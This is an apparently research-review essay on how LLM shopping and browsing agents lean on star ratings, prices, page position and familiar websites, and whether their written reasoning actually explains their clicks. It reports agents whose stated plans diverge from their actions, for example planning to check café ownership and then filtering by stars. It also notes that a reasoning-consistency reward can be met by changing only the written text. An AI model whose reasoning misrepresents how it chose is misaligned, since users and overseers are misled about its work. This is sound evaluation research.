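| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | −10.0* |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9* | −0.9* | 88.8 |
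| People | 5.0* | 9.4* | 4.0* |

With two products to choose from and other things being equal, o4 Mini picked the higher-rated one about 91% of the time and the lower-rated one about 9%, a difference of 81.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the higher-rated one about 73% of the time, and people about 52%. The difference was more than 30 points for 14 of the 17 models.

Unlike ACES, this experiment used the products' real ratings, so the higher-rated product in a pair might also have been better in ways an agent could see from the rest of its page. The human results make this less of a worry, because people would probably have chosen the higher-rated products more often too if those products had been obviously more attractive.

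The human baseline doesn't show that individual people ignore ratings, however. One shopper may always choose the higher-rated product while another always chooses the cheaper one, and their average will look like indifference. Asking one model to choose 1,500 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling thirty people. The comparison does show that if everyone delegated their shopping to o4 Mini, the higher-rated product would have a much larger market share than it does when people choose for themselves.

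When both products had the same rating, many agents relied more on price. The effect of a lower price on o3 rose from 15.2 points to 83.3. When prices matched as well, the effect of an added sentence on o3 was 48.4 points, up from 7.7 in the original test. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents go through the cues in order, starting with ratings, much like Tversky's shopper who eliminates options one feature at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, since it responded less to price when the ratings matched. However, the matched tests used different pairs of products, so the comparison is loose.

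A smaller test with three products found even larger effects. Being the highest rated raised a product's chances of being chosen by 73.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 90.9 with GPT-5 and 98.0 with o3. The test used only 20 sets of products, but there was no sign in it that ratings matter less when there are more options.

All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with GPT-6 or the latest Claude models. The OpenAI models that reason before answering relied on ratings more than GPT-4o did, so there is no obvious reason to expect this reliance to decrease as models improve.

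### How big a gap has to be

Cherep and colleagues also tested whether larger rating differences have larger effects. They chose new pairs with a wide range of rating differences and estimated the effect of a "1-point" difference. The effect was rarely significant, except for Claude Sonnet 4. They conclude that modest differences are enough to sway an agent and that larger ones add little.

The paper doesn't define a point, and the meaning of the result depends on the scale. The shop displays ratings as percentages, such as 70%. If a point is one percentage point, it equals a twentieth of a star, and it would be surprising if it mattered. If a point is a full star, or 20 percentage points, the result seems to contradict the main experiment, where gaps of at most half a star had large effects.

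These findings could be reconciled if agents respond mainly to which product is rated higher, and less to the size of the gap. Suppose an agent picks the higher-rated product 80% of the time whether the gap is 3 points or 30. A straight line fitted to those choices would be nearly flat, which would suggest that ratings hardly matter. The researchers found a similar pattern for prices, where most of the effect came from whether a product was clearly cheaper, rather than how much cheaper it was. For ratings, they report only the effect of one point, which they don't define. The ACES results suggest that the size of the gap matters at least when it is small, since agents missed the best product less often when ratings were more spread out.

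### What a choice rate hides

Choice rates are a poor way to compare strong cues, because no cue can win more than 100% of choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead measure how much extra an agent will let the user pay. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raise that product's price in steps, up to 26%. The sentence's price equivalent is the smallest increase at which the model recommends the product no more than half the time.

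When headphones were priced equally, GPT-4o chose the pair with an added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of sentence. The price equivalents of these six kinds ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $28 on a $130 pair. The table includes four of them and one kind that led GPT-4o to choose the pair less often.

| Added sentence | Share of choices at equal price | Price equivalent |
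|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| A neutral factual statement | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | At least 95% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

In the last case, the other product's description presented the same fact negatively, as 1 out of 10 buyers returning it. GPT-4o chose the positively worded product less often than the one with limited stock, but accepted a premium fourteen times as large for it.

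Buecheler and colleagues always gave the two products the same rating, so their study doesn't measure how much a star is worth. However, a neutral sentence won nearly every choice in it despite being worth almost nothing, which suggests that ratings, in experiments that did vary them, may also be only a tiebreaker between similar products. ABxLab's three-product test found effects of 90 points or more, but these don't show how much the user would pay for the agent's preference. ACES does, because its model includes price. An extra 0.1 stars offset a price increase of 35% for Claude Sonnet 4, 67% for GPT-4.1 and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

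Those figures are higher than the value of any sentence in the table, but the experiments differ too much to compare directly. A 10% price difference is easier to notice between two otherwise nearly identical products than among eight that differ in many ways.

A price equivalent depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as the strength of the cue, so a model that barely responds to price will seem very easy to influence. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o picked the more expensive one 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro picked it 44% of the time. Nova Micro also kept recommending the best-selling product when it cost more than twice as much as the other, which probably reflects its weak response to price more than the effect of the cue.

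Some of the results suggest that agents treat cues as information. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine. However, GPT-4o also paid a large premium for the wording of the sentences about keeping and returning headphones, which gave it no new information. Sensible reliance on cues can explain the first result but not the second.

The paper appeared in October 2026, but its main model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The other models often responded differently. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, gave the audio experts' recommendation a probability of 1.5%. Even for GPT-4o, rewording the task changed the value of strong cues by up to eight percentage points, so the exact figures matter less than their rough order.

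### One sentence about price

None of the tests so far gave the agent a priority that could compete with the rating. Allouah and colleagues tried two changes to the ACES prompt. One told the agent to ignore position and consider only the description, price, ratings, number of reviews and perhaps badges. The other added the sentence "The user is price sensitive." to those instructions.

The raw coefficients are hard to compare across prompts, because they also depend on how consistently the agent chooses. Dividing the rating coefficient by the price coefficient mostly avoids this problem. An extra 0.1 stars offsets a price increase of

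exp(0.1 × *β*_rating / |*β*_price|) − 1

where each *β* is a coefficient in the logit model. The same method gives the price increase that a place in the top row would offset. These are the results from runs in September 2025, when the team also repeated the original test:

| Model and advantage | Original prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, and user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
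| Claude Sonnet 4, 0.1 stars | 32% | 39% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1, 0.1 stars | 64% | 68% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.1 stars | 34% | 34% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 40% | 23% | −3% |

The prompts for the last two columns differ by one sentence. Adding that sentence reduced the extra amount Claude Sonnet 4 would pay for 0.1 more stars on a $30 lamp from about $12 to about $1. This is strong evidence against the idea that ratings override whatever the user says.

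The instruction to ignore position had much less effect, so a user can reduce an agent's reliance on ratings more easily than its preference for the top of the page. The researchers report no significant change in Claude's preference for the top row, which seems too strict. The coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, each with a standard error of about 0.05, and that drop is unlikely to be chance, though most of the preference remained. Claude and GPT-4.1 also still favored the top row after the sentence about price, so the results partly support the view that layout decides the choice.

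The sentence about price also nearly eliminated the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge on Claude and GPT-4.1. That may be why badges made so little difference in CAVEAT, where every request gave the agent something specific to compare. The agents in ACES also followed other concrete instructions well. When only one product was within the user's budget, or matched the requested color or brand, GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models always chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 made a few mistakes with colors.

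### When the user distrusts reviews

Cherep and colleagues gave agents more direct instructions about ratings. For six of their models, they added a short profile of the user, such as "The user doesn't put much stock in what other customers think." Another profile described a user who values highly rated products. Other profiles covered price, experts' recommendations, and price and ratings together.

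The user profiles changed the agents' choices greatly. When the user put little stock in other customers' opinions, ratings lost most of their influence. When the user valued experts' recommendations, the agents almost always followed the added sentence and largely ignored price and ratings. Cherep and colleagues compare the profiles to switches because a stated preference dominated the decision, even when the agent had to give up a lot on everything else.

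This is the best evidence that agents can put ratings aside when a user wants them to. But as ratings lost influence, price gained it, although the user had said nothing about price. This is a problem because a person who distrusts reviews may want the agent to read the specifications carefully, not rely more on another number.

The agents also seem to have taken the instruction too far. Someone who "doesn't put much stock" in reviews might still want to know that one product has 90% approval and another 80%, and a user on a tight budget would often pay an extra dollar for something much better. A sensible assistant would adjust how much weight it gives each factor, but these agents came closer to replacing one rule with another. How readily they stop relying on ratings gives some support to the view that relying on them is sensible, but what they do next gives it less support.

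The test used two similar products and a user with one stated concern, so switching may be less complete on a busier page. It also didn't include models released since 2025, which might be better at giving a cue some weight without basing the whole choice on it.

### When the priority names no cue

Every instruction that worked in these experiments referred to something the agent could read on the page, such as the price, the color or other customers' opinions. A broad value like "I value tradition" doesn't, and neither ACES nor ABxLab included one, so the evidence comes from the few café runs recorded by Gebreegziabher and colleagues. In one of them, the agent planned to look for family-owned cafés and then filtered by stars anyway.

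The two sets of results fit together if agents have a default order of cues with ratings near the top. Naming a different cue would replace that default, but naming a value would leave the agent to work out which cue to use, and if it doesn't, it falls back on ratings. This would explain how agents can drop ratings on request and still choose a traditional café by its star rating. It is a guess, because the studies used different sites and mostly different models.

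If the guess is right, filters mostly don't replace users' concrete preferences, but they may replace their broad values. Users could then help by turning a broad value into concrete criteria themselves, such as asking for a café that is family-owned or more than thirty years old, because agents tend to skip that step. Adding that ratings don't matter much might also help, though an agent might then recommend the cheapest café.

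### Trusting a familiar website

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different cue, is less reassuring about concrete requests. It tested whether agents favor products, hotels and research papers from particular websites. Twelve models searched the web on behalf of users with specific requirements and chose from up to ten results at a time. The researchers presented each list repeatedly, so that every result appeared once in every position. A language model that couldn't see the source judged which requirements each result met.

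All 12 models preferred some websites even when the results met the same requirements. For example, every model favored Walmart, but only two favored Target. In some pairs of results, one met every requirement the other did, plus one more. Counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two, the typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavored site. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse result 2% of the time.

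The 68% could partly reflect good reasons to prefer a site's results, such as clearer descriptions or better products that the list of requirements doesn't capture. To isolate the effect of the name, Song, Park and colleagues also swapped the website names on pairs of results and left the rest of the text unchanged. In shopping, agents chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred site's name, depending on the model. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers.

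When a result didn't include a price, some agents wrote that a preferred shop usually had low prices. They were using the shop's name as a proxy for the missing price, much as one of the café agents took high ratings as a possible sign of tradition. To see how much the missing price mattered, the researchers gave both products the same acceptable price. All five models tested then chose the preferred shop less often, by between 2.8 percentage points (Qwen3.5-27B) and 28.3 (Tulu-3-8B). Qwen still chose it more than 90% of the time, so supplying the missing fact doesn't always remove the preference.

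As with the top row in ACES, asking the agent to disregard something did little, and giving it another reason to choose did more. Telling agents that the website had no relation to a product's price made almost no difference, while telling them that the disfavored shop usually had low prices reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. But the second instruction works by adding an opposite bias. Its claim about prices could be false, and whoever writes it has to know which shop the agent disfavors.

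The researchers also showed how training could create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with the name of an invented shop. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop about 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good. When the training split was even, they showed no preference. Training on an even split also removed most of the models' existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

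Agents could learn to rely on star ratings in the same way, even if they learned only from good choices, because in real data the higher-rated product is often the better one. Nobody has tested this for ratings. Rebalancing the training data would also be harder to justify, because a rating carries some information about quality.

This study covers more recent models than the others, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the swapping test, Luna, a small model, chose a product 27 points more often when the product carried a preferred shop's name. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences for particular websites than older ones. The study didn't include any Claude models or the largest models from OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't show whether those models have similar preferences.

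## Whether the agent's written reasoning explains its choice

An agent that plans to look for a family-owned café but then filters by star rating may have failed to carry out its decision. It may instead have understood what tradition meant but drawn a poor conclusion, such as that a high rating is good enough, and acted on that. Or its written reasoning may have had no influence, and it would have applied the filter whatever it wrote.

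These explanations make different predictions about what the agent writes just before it clicks, and about what happens if someone rewrites its reasoning at that point.

| Explanation | Decision written just before the click | Effect of rewriting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Failed execution | "Check who owns each café" | Unreliable, because the agent may fail to carry out the new decision too |
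| Poor conclusion | "Filter by rating" | The agent acts on the new conclusion |
| Reasoning without influence | Could be anything | None |

Most of the evidence that separates them comes from phone tasks, games and other simulations, often with small models.

### Phone agents that reason well and act badly

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six models that operate phone apps from screenshots, using three collections of recorded tasks in which every step has a known correct action. They scored each step twice, once for the action the agent took and once for the action its reasoning implied.

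They call the share of steps with correct reasoning and a wrong action the execution gap, and the share with wrong reasoning and a correct action the reasoning gap. Steps that are right on both counts raise both scores equally, so

reasoning score − action score = execution gap − reasoning gap

The reasoning score was higher in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, so the execution gap was usually the larger of the two. Both gaps shrank as one model, UI-TARS, grew from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, but even the largest version acted wrongly after correct reasoning in more than 10% of steps.

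This is weaker evidence for failed execution than it appears, because an action counted as correct only if every detail matched. An agent that meant to tap "Confirm" but missed the button would add to the execution gap. A missed tap can't explain the café run, where the agent operated the star filter correctly.

The gap may also be overstated, because another model worked out which action the reasoning implied, and it could see the screenshot. When the reasoning was vague, that model might have found the right action from the screenshot alone. Dong, Zhou and colleagues checked the model against human judgments and found it accurate, but they discarded the steps on which their two annotators disagreed or couldn't decide, which are probably the steps where the reasoning was hardest to interpret.

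The reasoning gap was larger in a few combinations. The researchers suspect these models had learned action shortcuts during training and acted without following their own reasoning. Similarly, an agent that had learned to search, filter and take the top result could do so even while its written reasoning discussed tradition.

### Poker players that ignore their own rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play Texas Hold'em poker and tested separately whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning and whether the move matched the stated decision.

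The second step was very reliable when the agent wrote its decision on a labeled line. When a program instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one, the apparent mismatch was more than ten times as high.

| Model | Mismatch, decision read from free text | Mismatch, decision read from labeled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
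| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable cases | 1.4% |

The program made errors because players weigh several moves before choosing one, and the last move they mention may be one they rejected. A program can misread a café agent's trace in the same way if the agent discusses ownership, price and ratings before settling on one. Gebreegziabher and colleagues read their traces themselves, so this error rate doesn't apply to their labels, but it is a reason to distrust any large gap between reasoning and action that a program has extracted from free text.

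The other step was less reliable. Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the final pot it would have to put in to stay in the hand), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7%. Its rule required a raise, but it called because the hand had only "marginal strength". Decisions that broke the agent's own rule made up a third of the errors Wang could classify, and about 11% of all decisions. Almost all of them (99.5%) were too cautious, so they weren't random arithmetic slips. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the share of decisions that broke it from 13.9% to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its rule in only 3.1% of decisions.

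This is the closest parallel to the café run. In both cases, the agent states a sensible criterion and then overrides it with a vaguer judgment. If the parallel holds, the agent's error is in its conclusion, and a user might get better results by telling it to apply the criterion strictly.

However, the poker agents wrote the decision and then immediately the move in the same reply, so matching them took little more than copying a word. The café agent wrote its plan before it searched. The poker results can't rule out that a plan loses influence as the agent moves from page to page.

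### Plans that fade between steps

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in a simulated file system. The agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job switched a file between locked and unlocked. The job's message named the file but not its new state, which the agent could always work out from the history.

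Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When the model reasoned before each action, about 2% did, even if the researchers deleted all its earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning mattered more in longer runs, lowering the rate from 4.6% to 1.7% over sixteen turns.

Old notes could also do harm when the agent didn't reason again. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then the job locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times with its notes and 10 times without them.

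A plan to look for family-owned cafés is also old by the time the agent reaches the filters, and it may no longer be in the model's prompt. The standard chat format for these Qwen models deletes earlier reasoning from the prompt and keeps only the replies. An agent running on software that does this could write an excellent plan and later choose a filter with only the user's request to guide it. The most informative part of a trace is therefore what the agent writes on the page where it ticks the filter.

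### Correct diagnoses and poor decisions

Newer and larger models can also understand a situation but handle it badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock through 50 simulated half-years. Each week, the model had to explain what it thought was happening and place an order. It could see only noisy signs of hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier.

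All four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23 on a scale where 0 is the cost of a simple rule that ignores the signs and 1 is the cost of a reference program that sees the same signs. Two of the models would have done better by ignoring the signs, and those two named the problems slightly faster than the others.

A model that makes the correct diagnosis still has to decide how much to order, so a poor conclusion about the amount explains these results at least as well as a failure to act on a good one. The reference program also knew the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words. Still, the results are a reason not to give an agent much credit for naming the right consideration in a diagnosis such as "Tradition means family-owned."

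*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) covers a simpler case, in which a model chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model calculates a score for each option, with higher scores for options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. According to Deb and Krishnan, the models reasoned correctly in 87% of decisions but still took the best option they had tried instead of the one they had scored highest. A café agent would be doing something similar if it wrote that it should check other places and then settled for the first acceptable one.

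### Professed values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares models' stated values with the actions they choose. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. In a separate prompt, the models chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. A language model had generated the 14,784 actions, and people had checked a sample.

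The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's main measure makes the gap look much larger. It is an F1 score,

F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *M*)

where *B* is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and *M* is the number of mismatches. The score leaves out every case in which the model accepted the value both times, although the models agreed with most values. GPT-3.5-turbo scored about 0.18 and GPT-4o-mini 0.56, which suggests a huge difference, but their mismatch rates were 19.2% and 15.5%.

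The study is also only loosely connected to web agents. The models stated their own values rather than a user's, chose between written descriptions instead of acting, and couldn't see their earlier answers when they chose. The results are a reason not to predict an agent's behavior by asking what it cares about, but they can't show whether reasoning written during a task influences the next click.

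### Rewriting the reasoning

To find out whether reasoning influences an action, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) gives a formal version of the test. Suppose an agent receives a request *q*, writes the reasoning steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and reaches the answer *a*. A tester replaces step *s*ₖ with a contradictory step *s*′ₖ and lets the agent continue from there, which gives a new answer:

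*a*\* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*′ₖ, …, *s*\*ₙ)

The agent also writes new steps after *s*′ₖ in response to the change. If *a*\* differs from *a* more often than in a plain rerun, the replaced step can influence the answer.

*RFEval* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful reasoning. The output must hold one position from beginning to end, and inserting an opposing argument must change the position of either the later reasoning or the answer. The family-owned café run would fail the first condition, which can be checked without an experiment. The second is rather lenient for a web agent, since an agent can meet it by changing what it writes while still clicking the same button.

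Mouseli and Moayedi ran a tightly controlled version of the test, using pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the two texts. This table shows how often the model moved the file.

| Model | Locked file, own reasoning | Locked file, swapped reasoning | Unlocked file, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
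| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 114 | 43 of 114 | 45 of 114 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 of 104 | 41 of 104 | 41 of 104 |

With the swapped text, the models treated a locked file almost exactly as if it were unlocked, even though the history showed it was locked. The reasoning therefore very likely has some influence. The result was less general for Qwen3.5-9B, which hardly responded to swaps when the lock had changed during the run.

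Smaller edits had little effect. When the researchers changed only the sentences that described the lock, the model's move changed in just one pair. They conclude that the model's action depends more on the plan in the text than on individual facts. In the café case, changing "founded in 1961" to "founded in 2021" might therefore have no effect, while changing "so I'll filter by rating" might change the whole run. If a tester edits one fact and the run stays the same, the reasoning may still affect the agent's choice.

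### Decisions that form before the words

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that adding a single sentence to a model's reasoning can change its choice if the sentence states a conclusion. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and made it choose immediately. The model switched to that move every time when it had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

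The model had to answer immediately, so it had no opportunity to detect the error in the added sentence. An agent that continues reasoning, as in *Project Ariadne*, might correct some of these errors.

The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning repeatedly to see when its choice settled, which was typically about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model stated its choice, the choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). So a sentence like "therefore I'll go left" usually reports a decision already made. The earlier reasoning may still have influenced the choice, since the average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 at the start to 0.92 near the end.

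The belief-action gap in the title is a separate measure. The researchers estimated from the model's internal activity where it "believed" it was in the maze, and estimated from its behavior how much it valued each position. For a move *a*, the gap is

*R* = max E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)]

Here *g* is the estimated value of the position that a move leads to, E averages over the places where the model might believe it is, and the maximum is over all four moves *a*′. A large *R* means the model passed up a move that looked better given its own beliefs. Reasoning lowered the average *R* from 0.467 to 0.268.

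This is weak evidence that reasoning brings actions into line with beliefs, because the estimated values are unreliable. They predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, when guessing would get 25%. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the two averages may not be on the same scale. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model chose a direction that was blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked.

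### Changing the page as well

Editing an agent's written reasoning can show whether the reasoning affects its choice, but not what led the agent to write it. Suppose Halo Coffee's 4.7-star rating leads an agent to write that a popular café must be a local institution, without mentioning the rating. Replacing that sentence would change the agent's choice, but it wouldn't reveal that the rating had prompted the sentence. To find this out, a tester has to change the rating and let the agent write its own reasoning.

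Cherep and colleagues did this kind of experiment with shopping agents and compared the measured effects with the agents' traces. They had GPT-4o list which factors the agents mentioned in the traces and which decided the choice. The factors mentioned matched the measured effects well. The experiments also suggested that the agents put ratings first and price second, but this order was hard to see in the traces, and GPT-4o often attributed the decision to "other" factors. The researchers warn that traces may not reflect how a model decides, and they trust the experiments more.

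This is the most relevant evidence for shopping, but the main experiments gave those agents no competing priority, so they had no particular reason to leave ratings out of their reasoning. The café agents had instructions to refer only to the user's value, so their omission of ratings is weaker evidence about whether their written reasoning explains their choices.

### Training agents to act as they reason

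If the trouble is a mismatch between reasoning and action, one could train it away. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, tried this with a phone agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave it a reward with two parts:

reward = *λ* × (match with the correct action) + (1 − *λ*) × (match between reasoning and action)

The tests included "trap" steps, where something covered the screen or the instruction no longer matched the screen, and the agent should usually go back or stop. The agent's success rate on these steps rose from 13.9% to 80.2%.

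The reward for matching reasoning and action contributed little to this. Without it, the same method still reached 78.6%. The agent learned to handle traps mostly by practicing on them. Training without trap examples left it at 16.8%, while imitating good examples had already brought it to 71.2% before any rewards were used.

Rewarding consistency also might not stop agents from using ratings as a shortcut, because an agent can become consistent by changing only what it writes. An agent that writes "I'll take the highest-rated café" and then chooses it would earn the full consistency reward, but the user who asked for tradition would be no better off. The correct-action part of the reward would have to prevent this, so someone would have to decide which action is correct for a user who values tradition.

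### What a trace can show about a star filter

A trace can help locate a fault. If the agent writes "four stars suggests an established café" and ticks the filter, it has reached a poor conclusion and acted on it. If it writes "now I'll check who owns each café" and ticks the star filter on the same page, it has failed to do what it decided. The poker results suggest that agents rarely fail in this second way when the action comes right after the decision, so a poor conclusion is the better first guess for a café agent. This remains a guess because card games and file locks have clear rules, and there are none for what makes a café traditional.

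An agent's written reasoning can't establish that ratings played no part in its choice, even if it discusses tradition at length. It is also weak evidence that the agent checked anything. If the agent writes that a café has been in one family since 1961, that claim has little support unless the trajectory includes a page with that information.

Nobody seems to have tried replacing the written reasoning of a shopping agent that was given a broad value to follow, although the experiment would be simple. A tester could stop the café agent just before it ticks the star filter, replace its latest reasoning with "I'll open each café's page and check who owns it", and let it continue. If the agent then opened the pages, its original reasoning had probably led it to the filter. If it ticked the filter anyway, better reasoning alone wouldn't have changed its choice.

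## How a test can tell a shortcut from a sound choice

If a user values tradition and the highest-rated café in town is also the oldest, an agent that filters by star rating will recommend the same café as an agent that reads every café's page. A test that grades only the recommendation will give both agents the same score. To tell them apart, a tester needs tasks in which the two methods lead to different cafés, and a record of what each agent looked at before it chose.

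### Building the test

Before running any agent, the tester should write down what counts as evidence of the priority. For tradition, that might be a founding year before 2000 and an independent owner. Every café's page has to state its founding year and owner, or agents will fail for missing information that the site never had. For CAVEAT, Li and colleagues had a second researcher confirm that each criterion in a request matched something on the page, and a researcher completed every task by hand. They also invented all the product and seller names, so that agents couldn't rely on what they had learned about real brands in training. A test with real cafés wouldn't prevent this, since a model may have learned which café in Vienna is the oldest.

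The next cases are conflict cases, in which the top-rated option is not the best fit. The five cafés from the earlier example are one such case, with the chain café Halo Coffee rated highest (4.7) and the old family café Lindqvist's rated lowest (3.9). One set isn't enough, because an agent might favor or avoid a café for something incidental, such as its name. Twenty sets with different names, towns and rating gaps would be much better. Some should include near misses of the kind CAVEAT used, such as an old café that a chain has bought.

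The tester then gives the agent the same cafés with three different requests:

- "Find me a café for Saturday morning."
- "Find me a café for Saturday morning. I value tradition."
- "Find me the café that has been open longest."

The request without a priority shows what the agent picks by default. If it picks the same café for a user who values tradition, the value probably had no effect. The concrete request shows whether the agent can find founding years when it knows to look for them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also compared runs with no priority, runs with a value and runs with a preference, but none of their six preferences was a concrete version of tradition, so their results can't show whether the agent in the café run was unable to find old cafés or just didn't look.

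To isolate the effect of ratings, the tester swaps them, so that Lindqvist's now has 4.7 stars and Halo Coffee has 3.9, and keeps everything else the same. If the page lists the highest-rated café first, swapping the ratings also swaps the positions, and position alone can change what an agent buys, so the tester should choose a random order and keep it through the swap. The reviews also have to be neutral enough to fit either rating. The replica sites from the café study are public and would be a convenient starting point, but the tester would have to switch off the language model that orders their results.

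Finally, the test needs cases in which the rating is the right cue, such as "Find me the highest-rated café." Without them, a developer could get a perfect score by training the agent to avoid the café with the most stars. A harder case is "I value tradition, but nothing under four stars," for which the best answer is The Copper Kettle. An agent that can only switch between cues, as the agents in ABxLab seemed to do, would probably get this wrong.

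### Four measures

Four numbers describe how an agent chooses in this test.

1. The **top-rated win rate** is the share of runs in conflict cases in which the agent picks the highest-rated option.
2. The **rating effect** is how much more often the agent picks an option when it has the high rating instead of the low one. For Lindqvist's, it equals *P*(picked | 4.7 stars) − *P*(picked | 3.9 stars).
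3. The **filter loss** is the share of suitable options that a filter was hiding when the agent committed. It equals 1 − *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of suitable options and *k* is the number still on the list.
4. The **evidence coverage** is the number of options for which the relevant evidence had appeared on the agent's screen before it committed.

The tester takes the last two from the log of pages and filters, not from the agent's own account of its search.

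### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose a tester runs two agents on the five cafés, 100 times for each request. The filtering agent usually ticks "4 stars and above" and picks the café with the most stars. The reading agent opens the cafés' own pages, but it often mixes up what it has read or gives up without an answer. The table shows invented counts of how often each agent recommended Halo Coffee, Lindqvist's, or neither.

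| Request | Filtering agent: Halo / Lindqvist's / other | Reading agent: Halo / Lindqvist's / other |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | 84 / 5 / 11 | 66 / 12 / 22 |
| "I value tradition" | 78 / 12 / 10 | 18 / 46 / 36 |
| "I value tradition", ratings swapped | 4 / 86 / 10 | 12 / 52 / 36 |
| Open longest | 9 / 81 / 10 | 10 / 58 / 32 |
| Highest rated | 97 / 0 / 3 | 91 / 2 / 7 |

Lindqvist's is the right answer for the user who values tradition, whatever its rating. The filtering agent found it in 12 + 86 = 98 of 200 runs, and the reading agent in 46 + 52 = 98 of 200. Both have a success rate of 49%. The four measures, however, are very different:

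| Measure for "I value tradition" | Filtering agent | Reading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated win rate | 78% | 18% |
| Rating effect | 74 points | 6 points |
| Filter loss | 42% | 5% |
| Evidence coverage | 1.4 of 5 cafés | 4.1 of 5 cafés |

The filter loss and evidence coverage come from the runs with the original ratings. Two cafés, Lindqvist's and The Copper Kettle, count as suitable, and the star filter hides one of them, so each run that ends with the filter on has a filter loss of 50%. The filtering agent left it on in 84 of 100 runs, so its average filter loss is 42%. The reading agent left it on in 10. After the swap, the same filter hides Halo Coffee instead, and the filter loss drops to zero although the agent behaves the same way. A low filter loss may therefore be luck unless it comes from a conflict case.

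With 100 runs, these percentages are still uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a share *p* from *n* independent runs is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the filtering agent's win rate, this gives 78% ± 8 points, or about 70% to 86%. The reading agent's interval runs from about 10% to 26%, so the two agents clearly differ. For the rating effect, the variances of the two shares add up:

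(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

The filtering agent's rating effect is 74 ± 9 points. The reading agent's is 6 ± 14, which is compatible with no effect or with one of 20 points. So 100 runs are enough to detect an agent that relies heavily on ratings, but not to confirm that an agent ignores them. Narrowing the reading agent's interval to ± 5 points would take about 765 runs of each version.

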